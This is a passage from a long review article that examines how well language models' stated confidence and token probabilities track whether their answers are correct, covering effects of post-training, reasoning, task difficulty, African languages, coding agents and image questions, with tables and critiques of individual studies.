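| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |

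GPT-5 Nano did about as well as the much larger GPT-5 by this measure, but the two are harder to compare because Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Opus's confidence added considerably more to what its accuracy alone would give. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, so newer models aren't always better.

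The top models score well partly because of the choice of questions. A quarter of the questions are about things the models could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models that state 25% confidence on those questions and high confidence on arithmetic get credit for an easy distinction. They might do much worse on questions that all look answerable.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

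Tao and colleagues write that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, improved all three of their signals in Qwen3. Their results support this for stated confidence, where ECE fell and AUROC rose after post-training in all six pairs of models. For token probabilities, however, ECE rose in all six pairs, by 0.016 to 0.104, even though AUROC improved in five. Post-training seems to have made the probabilities too high without making them worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. This fits the early finding by Kadavath and colleagues that adjusting the temperature largely corrected the miscalibration after post-training.

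For stated confidence, Zhang and colleagues found higher ECE in instruction-tuned models than in base models, while Tao and colleagues found the opposite. Differences in their prompts may explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave the base models worked examples with confidence scores, which may have kept the models' ratings lower. Tao and colleagues gave every model the same prompt without examples.

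Xie and colleagues offer a theory of why training methods affect calibration differently. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, and the training penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. If 60% of similar questions have the answer A, the model should learn to give A a probability of 0.6.

Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for producing right answers. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being right, B has a 40% chance, and the model chooses A with probability q. Its expected reward is:

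0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the probability of A towards 1 even though A is wrong 40% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, can have a similar effect. It rewards the model for widening the gap between the two replies' probabilities, without tying those probabilities to real frequencies.

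Xie and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, using data from seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning raised average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while the other two methods made confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same tasks as the test and included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so the fine-tuned model may have learned what its mistakes on those tasks look like. The gain might not carry over to other tasks.

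*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed one openly documented model, Tülu 3, from its Llama base through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Confident errors became more common at each stage. The final version made 852 of them, 37% more than after DPO and 13.7 times as many as the base model. These counts are good evidence of growing overconfidence but little evidence about discrimination, because a model that becomes more confident in all its answers will make more confident errors even if its confidence still ranks those answers in the same order.

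The effect of training also depends on when researchers read the signal. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics problems:

- The first imitated correct solutions from a stronger model.
- The second received a reward for each right answer.
- The third wrote its own attempts and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them, a method called on-policy distillation.

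Confidence here means how strongly the model's probabilities concentrated on a few tokens. Measured before any reasoning, it predicted whether a model would solve a problem with an average AUROC of 0.64 for the distilled model, 0.53 for the imitating model and 0.32 for the model trained on rewards. The last figure is below chance, so the rewarded model tended to be more confident on problems it failed. On the largest set of problems, its AUROC was 0.255. Reversing its scores would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734, so its confidence still contained information about correctness.

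The order changed after reasoning. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of each model's solutions with the highest average confidence and took a majority vote among them. The rewarded model's accuracy rose to 62.8%, from 57.4% with a vote over all its solutions, while the other two models' accuracy fell by about five points. The test compared solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't show that confidence can separate solved problems from unsolved ones. More than half of the rewarded model's average gain came from one small set of competition problems.

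Developers can train models to state confidence that better matches their correctness. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. After this training, most of the model's errors came with low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added a round of fine-tuning before this kind of reinforcement learning. Each training answer had a confidence target based on how often the model solved the question and whether that answer was right. The extra step improved calibration and discrimination over 16 benchmarks. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after training for calibration, stated confidence on programming tasks clustered on a few values that right and wrong answers shared.

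### Reasoning training

In the Qwen3 results above, turning on reasoning greatly reduced ECE, but it also raised accuracy by as much as 25 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy plus ECE is 0.91 both with and without reasoning, so its average stated confidence probably didn't change. AUROC also improved for most model sizes, which the rise in accuracy alone doesn't explain as easily.

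*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* provides a better control by including factual questions on which reasoning hardly affects accuracy. On one set of trivia questions, GLM-4 was right 81.4% of the time and its reasoning version 82.4%, but ECE fell from 0.084 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.777. On a second set, the reasoning version was seven percentage points less accurate but still had better ECE and AUROC. Calibration worsened when the researchers removed steps such as exploring alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning. It improved in non-reasoning models when prompts showed them how to reason this way.

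The paper reports that reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count needs checking because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main results, probably due to a copying error. Discrimination improved only slightly on harder questions. For example, one pair's AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.537 on graduate-level questions outside mathematics.

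GLM-4's AUROC on mathematics fell with reasoning, from 0.681 to 0.633 on one benchmark. The researchers attribute such exceptions to the multiple-choice format. Ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when their result matched one of the options, and 85% when they had to pick the closest. The paper calls this an unearned advantage, but a result that matches no option is real evidence of a mistake. Models don't have that evidence when a question has no options.

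These findings are compatible with the evidence that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence. Xie and colleagues and *The Alignment Paradox* measured probabilities inside the model, while the reasoning study measured the confidence models stated after working through a question. Some of the reasoning models in that study, such as R1-Distill-Qwen, also learned by imitating another model's reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning.

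### Average confidence across models

Some studies instead test whether more confident models are more accurate. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations, each in three wordings, for a total of 1,965. Across the models, mean confidence on correct answers correlated with accuracy at −0.40, so the weaker models tended to state higher confidence.

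Omar gives a p-value of 0.001 for this correlation, but the published averages for the 12 models give a correlation of −0.43 and a p-value of about 0.17. The reported value would fit 60 data points, one for each combination of model and medical specialty, but the five results from each model aren't independent. So the evidence that weaker models are more confident is suggestive at best.

The correlation across the 12 models was negative, but a correlation across models can't show whether any one model is less confident when it is wrong. Omar's averages for right and wrong answers are more useful for that. GPT-4o's mean confidence was 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong, while Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when wrong. If the published standard deviations describe individual answers, the correlation between confidence and correctness across questions was weak for both models, at about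 +0.15 for GPT-4o and −0.05 for Qwen2-7B.

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, make a similar claim about four models. The title refers to a theory in psychology that less competent people overestimate themselves more. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was right 23.3% of the time with a mean confidence of 95.7%, while the more accurate models were less overconfident. However, when all models state high confidence, the less accurate ones are bound to be more overconfident, regardless of how well they can judge their own ability.

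Kimi K2's reported accuracy is doubtful too. It scored 6.6% on a benchmark with four options per question, where guessing would get about 25%, so the evaluation script probably misread many of its replies. Among the other three models, the more accurate ones aren't always better calibrated.

Within each of the four models, the correlation between confidence and correctness was between 0.01 and 0.18. Only the highest correlation, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, has no visible problems. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Ghosh and Panday report a mean confidence of 86.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a standard deviation of 41.0, but the standard deviation can't exceed about 35 with that mean. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro are also impossible, so some confidence values in the data must be wrong.

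### Recent frontier models

Lee's study of three handwritten exam answers includes several leading models of mid-2026. The correlations below pool four versions of the prompt. Each session produced three matches, which depend on one another because a model could use each label only once, so the last column gives a rough recalculation that counts each session as one observation.

| Model | Mean confidence | SD | Correlation | Published p-value | p-value by session |
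|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.12 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.02 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 | < 0.001 | 0.002 |

Lee describes one positive correlation, three negative ones and two that are indistinguishable from zero. After allowing for the sessions, only the negative correlations for Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o are distinguishable from zero. Pooling the prompts also makes the correlations harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time when the prompt gave no source for the answers, but 69% when the prompt attributed them to a community-college biology final. If its confidence also fell with that label, the change of prompt explains some of its positive correlation.

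The study's bigger limitation is still that it used only three texts, especially since they share a topic and Lee chose them because the youngest writer sounded the oldest. The study is good evidence that current models' confidence can be uninformative, but we can't learn much from it about how often this happens.

It also compares two generations of OpenAI models. Without any source label, GPT-4o's mean confidence was 60 points above its accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was one point above. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable correlation with whether its answers were correct.

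Other tests of recent models found stronger discrimination. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with a model called Jev on medical questions. GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 8.4 to 16.0 points, depending on the benchmark, but had an AUROC of 0.801 on one set of questions and 0.768 on another. Jev's AUROC was higher on the first set, at 0.845, and much lower on the second, at 0.645. A single benchmark therefore can't show which of two models has more informative confidence.

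In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 87 open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of resolving each. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies it would resolve about 54, but it resolved nine. Despite this overconfidence, the AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates could still have helped someone decide which conjectures to try first. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes. If the estimates were unrelated to the outcomes, it would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so 0.714 is roughly two standard deviations above chance.

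*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that required them to find evidence. The models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more, which is a serious problem for anyone who trusts high-confidence answers. Measuring discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also requires the matching figure for right answers. A threshold of 80 would be almost useless if 75% of right answers also reached it, but would have some value if 99% did.

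How well confidence tracks correctness is also becoming harder to measure in the strongest models. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested several OpenAI models on 108 medical judgements each. AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for the small, older GPT-4.1 nano and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano, so it didn't rise steadily with capability. GPT-5.5 got every answer right, so AUROC, which compares confidence on right and wrong answers, can't be calculated for it. Its mean confidence was 78.6%, so it was underconfident on this test.

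### Predicting another model's errors

If a model's confidence came from special access to its own knowledge, the model should predict its own errors better than another model could. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When the two were given the answers, Qwen was better at predicting the correctness of both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. When they were given only the questions, they did about equally well, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own correctness.

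The test without answers is not decisive. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate, and two predictors that had learned almost nothing would also have tied.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, which they call a generalized correctness model, on the graded answers of eight models. It is based on the small model Qwen3-8B and estimates the chance that a reply is correct from the question, the reply and the name of the model that gave it. The table compares its AUROC on MMLU with that of a predictor trained only on the target model's answers and that of the target model's own P(True), the probability it assigns to its answer being correct.

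| Model whose answers it judges | Own P(True) | Predictor trained on that model | General predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | – | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The general predictor was not trained on answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, so much of what it learned applies across models. It also predicted the correctness of answers from Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, better than a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers (0.867 against 0.835). Part of its advantage may come from training on eight times as many graded answers as each specialised predictor. Qwen3-32B is an exception to the general pattern, because its own P(True) came close to both trained predictors without extra training.

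Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that models share rather than a form of introspection. Much of that skill may be grading answers against known facts, such as the capital of Australia, which requires no information about the model that answered. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name barely changed AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.847, which supports this reading.

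Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such tests can hide genuine self-knowledge. Models tend to fail on the same questions. In their data, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A signal that one model will fail therefore predicts the other's failure too. (For the same reason, testing a second model on the same questions is far from an independent replication.)

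One study trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then tested them only on questions where one of the two models being compared was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness about 5% better than another model's did. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

The test may exaggerate the size of the factual advantage. During training, a probe on another model's activations learns that signs of that model's success usually predict the target's success. On the test questions, the opposite is true by design, so this learned pattern leads the probe to wrong predictions. But that can happen only if the other model's activations contain information about that model's own success, so the result still suggests that models' activations contain some private information about which facts they can recall.

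The general predictor's ranking also carried over to a new set of questions. After training on MMLU alone, it had an AUROC of 0.896 on trivia, matching a predictor trained on trivia. Its calibration did not carry over, as its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia predictor. Xiao and colleagues lowered it to 0.031 by adjusting the general predictor's scores using 5% of the trivia data.

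## The link across task types, difficulty and languages

The same model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. (The results for individual models imply lower figures when every question counts equally, about 81% and 72%, but the same nine-point gap.) The table shows the average across models for each set.

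| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from a US college admission test | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a US law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
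| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four, but overconfidence didn't rise steadily with difficulty, partly because of the tests themselves. In HaluEval, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, 52% of which were true, so every model had the same "accuracy". Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, so it accepted most of the false ones.

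The confidence request also differed in format, with one number for BoolQ and a probability for every option on the multiple-choice sets. Assigning a probability to every option may have lowered the number for the chosen one, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the logic puzzles used the same format as SciQ and produced the most overconfidence.

The logic puzzles also show that difficulty depends on both the model and the question. Four models solved about 96% of them and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven solved only 37% but stated 78% confidence. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups, and confidence by 16.

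### LifeEval

Question sets differ in much more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a single task. Each question works like this:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years.
2. The model guesses his age at death, say 78.
3. It states its confidence that the guess is within a given radius of the truth, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
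4. The researchers calculate the actual chance from US Social Security life tables. For a radius of 5, they add up the man's chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83.
5. They subtract the actual chance from the stated confidence.

The calculation in the fourth step is:

chance of success = Σ (chance of surviving to age i) × (chance of then dying at age i)

The sum runs over every age i within the radius, and the survival chances take into account the age already reached.

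At the narrowest radius, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual chance of success was 9.6%. At the widest, their confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. The chance of success therefore rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46.

Ten of the 11 models' guesses succeeded 53% to 55% of the time, close to the 56.8% average for the best possible guesses. Differences in calibration between those ten therefore come almost entirely from their stated confidence.

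To measure how confidence responded to difficulty, the team fitted a line predicting overconfidence from difficulty, defined as 1 minus the best achievable chance of success. When guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't fall. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its average confidence stayed near 80% whether the radius was one year or 20 years.

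Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. A judge model found strong evidence of this in half of GPT-o3's replies and over 70% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But it found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's replies, and that model's slope was only 0.18, so memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

### Why a correlation of 0.94 is not what it seems

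In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of success for reasoning models, and 0.48 for other models. Both figures are far higher than the correlations in most other studies, such as the 0.12 that Lee found for Claude Fable 5. Lee's figure isn't directly comparable, because it correlates confidence with whether each answer was right instead of with a known probability.

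A right-or-wrong outcome contains chance variation that no model could predict. Suppose a model states 70% whenever its guess has a 70% chance of success. Its confidence matches the probability perfectly, but three in ten of those guesses will still turn out wrong, and nothing the model could have known in advance would identify them. If confidence contains no information about the outcome beyond this probability, the two correlations have a simple relationship:

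correlation with outcome = correlation with chance × SD(chance) ÷ SD(outcome)

The averages at the different radii suggest that the chances of being correct in LifeEval have a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 0.5 for right-or-wrong outcomes at 53% accuracy. If confidence were correlated with those outcomes instead of the chances, the correlation of 0.94 would fall to about 0.56, and the correlation of 0.48 would fall to 0.29.

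Even a correlation of 0.56 would be hard to match on an ordinary benchmark, because LifeEval's chances of success range from under 10% to over 90% and each prompt states the radius that largely determines them. If questions had an average accuracy of 80% and their chances of success had a standard deviation of 0.1, a correlation of 0.94 between confidence and the chance of success would mean a correlation of only 0.24 between confidence and the actual outcome.

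### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour regression to the mean as the explanation. If confidence is a noisy indicator of accuracy, it will tend to be closer to its average than accuracy is. Confidence will then be too high where accuracy is unusually low, and too low where accuracy is unusually high.

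This can happen even to a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. The model isn't given the difficulty of each question, only a clue that indicates it correctly 80% of the time.

- When the clue points to an easy question, the model is right 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4), so it states 80%.
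- When the clue points to a hard question, it is right 50% of the time, so it states 50%.
- On the easy questions, its average confidence is 74%, which is 16 points too low.
- On the hard questions, its average confidence is 56%, which is 16 points too high.

The hard-easy effect appears here only because the researcher sorts the questions by their true difficulty, which was not available to the model. The effect alone therefore doesn't show that a model misuses the information it has.

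The argument is less convincing for LifeEval, where the prompt tells the model how wide the range is, so Claude Haiku 3 didn't have to work out that a one-year radius is harder to hit than a 20-year one. Its nearly constant confidence looks more like a failure to use an obvious clue than noise in judging difficulty. Noise also can't explain overconfidence across a representative mix of questions, since average confidence and accuracy are both 65% in the example above.

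Because of this effect, any overall figure for overconfidence depends on which tests are used. If Michael and colleagues had used only SciQ and SAT-EN, they would have concluded that models are underconfident. A correction fitted on easy questions could also worsen calibration on hard ones, because it would raise confidence that is already too high.

### Ranking answers of similar difficulty

The hard-easy effect concerns average confidence, not how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* tested that ranking with English questions from MMLU, using the error rates of 5,226 other models to measure difficulty. Token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 across all the questions, but only 0.54 on the hardest tenth, barely above chance.

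Much of the original 0.82 therefore seems to have come from telling easy questions from hard ones. That is useful when a system receives both, but less useful for an expert who asks only hard questions.

Models are not very good at recognising difficulty either. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measured a problem's difficulty by the share of models that failed it, then compared several signals with that measure. One signal was the average entropy of a model's token probabilities, which measures how widely they spread over possible next tokens. Its rank correlations with difficulty were only 0.26 and 0.24. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They gave the very hardest problems high ratings, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their own success. Adding a red herring hurt performance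 most on problems the model had rated easy.

### African languages

Comparisons between languages have the same problem, because models usually make more mistakes in languages with less training text. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* covers 16 African languages with several benchmarks that human translators adapted from English. Its main results come from seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on AfriMMLU, which has 500 multiple-choice questions per language.

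Accuracy in the African languages was about half that in English. AUROC was also lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English for token-probability confidence, and 0.54 compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

In the African languages, stated confidence was also worse calibrated than token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429. In English, the two were almost equal. The extra error appeared in six of the seven models and remained when both prompts produced the same answer. It was small on a second benchmark, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, so it may not be a general feature of these languages.

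The lower AUROC could mean that models' confidence works less well in African languages, or simply that the questions are harder for the models in those languages. The study compares the languages in three ways:

| English questions in the comparison | Gap in AUROC for token probabilities |
|---|---|
| All questions | 0.22 in favour of English |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy matches African accuracy | Close to zero |
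| Questions grouped by their difficulty in English, with the groups weighted equally | Most of the gap remains |

Neither the second nor the third comparison settles how much of the AUROC difference between languages is due to difficulty. The second seems to show that difficulty explains all of it, but matching accuracy compares the answers in African languages with the English questions on which confidence also tracks correctness poorly. The third seems to show that difficulty explains little, but grouping questions by their difficulty in English does not make them equally hard in both languages. Accuracy was still lower in the African languages in almost every group, and the groups with the largest differences in accuracy also tended to have the largest differences in AUROC (correlation 0.86).

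Machine-translating the questions into English closed only about a quarter of the gap that remained at equal English difficulty. The overall gap was wider for larger models. Between Qwen2.5's 1.5-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

Whatever the cause, the practical effect is large. If a developer had the models decline their lowest-confidence questions until they made no more errors per answer in an African language than in English, they could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. Ranking the same answers perfectly by correctness would have allowed 50.8%. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of token probabilities from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the ranking unchanged, so the models could still answer only about 7.5% of the questions.

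### Recall and reasoning

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, 38 in all, across eight domains including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: its confidence, effort, ability, understanding and self-esteem, the pleasantness of the task, and the task's relevance to its goals. The researchers tested only whether these ratings predicted mistakes and took no position on whether they reflected anything like human effort or feeling.

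Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did, while the three emotional ratings added little. The best of the seven ratings had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This overstates the advantage somewhat, because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. But effort was the best rating most often, and adding it to confidence improved predictions for every model. A weak result for stated confidence may therefore be partly due to the word "confidence" in the question.

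Effort ratings were the most useful on most reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability ratings were more useful on tasks that mainly required recalling facts. This makes sense if recalling a wrong fact takes no more effort than recalling a right one.

Mistakes were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on multi-step reasoning, and on tasks with objective answers than on those requiring judgement. Task difficulty made no significant difference overall, but among reasoning tasks, mistakes were easier to predict on the easier ones.

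Tao and colleagues found the opposite pattern on MMLU-Pro: uncertainty estimates were better in reasoning subjects than in knowledge-heavy ones. MMLU-Pro uses one question format, while Bhattacharyya and colleagues' tasks vary in both format and the thinking they require. Their labels for recall and reasoning also came from a vote among three language models, which agreed only moderately. It's too early to say that confidence is generally more informative for one kind of task.

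### Long answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from short answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* tested whether confidence signals remain useful when a model writes out a long chain of scientific or mathematical reasoning. The main experiment used 685,000 responses from 12 models on seven datasets, and a separate experiment on answer-letter probabilities covered up to 20 models. Responses averaged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science questions.

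The researchers calculated four signals from the same stored responses:

- **Stated confidence** clustered on a few high values, whether or not the answer was right. The gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest datasets.
- **P(True)** was close to 1 for many models and showed no meaningful relationship with correctness.
- **Claim-conditioned probability** gives each token a score that reflects whether likely alternatives would contradict it, then multiplies the scores. This fails on long text. If all 500 tokens of an answer score 0.99, the product is 0.007.
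- **Sampling agreement**, the share of ten responses that reach the same conclusion, was well calibrated across models and datasets.

Sampling agreement has an advantage because it draws on ten responses, while the other signals use one. It fails when a model repeatedly makes the same mistake. But it may suit long answers better than the other signals do, because it compares only the conclusions, not the wording of the reasoning.

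The multiple-choice questions were easier than they sound, because the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. A model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time, and its sampled answers would always agree. Sampling agreement also did well on the arithmetic datasets, which don't have this problem.

The study's main comparison uses correlations over bins of confidence, which hide how much right and wrong answers overlap in confidence. It also gives each bin the same weight, whether it holds ten responses or 10,000. All the datasets have answers that are easy to check. Sampling agreement would be harder to calculate for an essay or a literature review, where two responses can agree on some points and differ on others.

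In the experiment on answer letters, token probabilities had a higher ECE on multi-step mathematics and graduate-level science than on general knowledge. The paper attributes this to the demands of reasoning, but the hard-easy effect could produce the same result if the models were less accurate on those questions.

### Code and multi-step tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they went on to solve. Within the Claude family, more capable models gave better estimates, but there was no such trend for Llama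 or GPT.

They then tested ten models on 499 tasks that required an agent to fix problems in real software projects. After each action, such as opening a file or running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing the work than at the first step, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

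*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models from late 2025 on 100 harder software tasks. For each task, a second copy of the model estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run tests. For the results in the last column, the researchers told it to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
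|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, even though the later estimate could draw on the finished code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured the reviewer, but 100 tasks are too few to establish this. If confidence contained no information about correctness, AUROC would have a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07 at these success rates, so most of the values in the table are less than two standard deviations from chance.

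The instruction to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for successes and failures, which does little to help tell them apart. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates produced a lower ECE (0.01 against 0.30) without the extra review. For Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates more on failed tasks, which would make failures easier to identify, but neither difference was statistically significant.

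The two studies found different changes in confidence during a task. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude models grew more overconfident as they worked, while Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that saw only an unfinished attempt. The fall was of little use for telling successes from failures, because confidence dropped by similar amounts on both.

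Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from their failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its AUROC had not improved and its stated confidence had fallen only a little, so it had mostly become more cautious about acting on the same estimates.

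## The link when models answer questions about images

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, which gives it a second way to go wrong. Suppose a question asks how much sales grew, and a chart shows bars of 40 and 60. A model might misread the taller bar as 50 and correctly subtract to get 10, or read both bars correctly and get the subtraction wrong. Leaving aside mistakes that happen to cancel out:

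chance of a right answer = chance of reading the image correctly × chance of reasoning correctly from that reading

If a model has a 70% chance of reading the image correctly and a 95% chance of reasoning correctly from what it read, its answer has about a 67% chance of being right. Swapping the two chances gives the same result. A stated confidence of 67% would be accurate in both cases, but the user couldn't tell from it whether to supply a sharper picture or check the reasoning.

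### Stated confidence across models

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had ten models reason step by step and then state their confidence as a percentage. The table shows results for six of the models on MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and on two sets of mathematics problems with diagrams.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | ECE | MathVista accuracy | ECE | MathVision accuracy | ECE |
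|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.242 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 48.5% | 0.388 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 46.7% | 0.474 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 47.9% | 0.485 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 49.9% | 0.466 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 45.5% | 0.418 | 24.9% | 0.660 |

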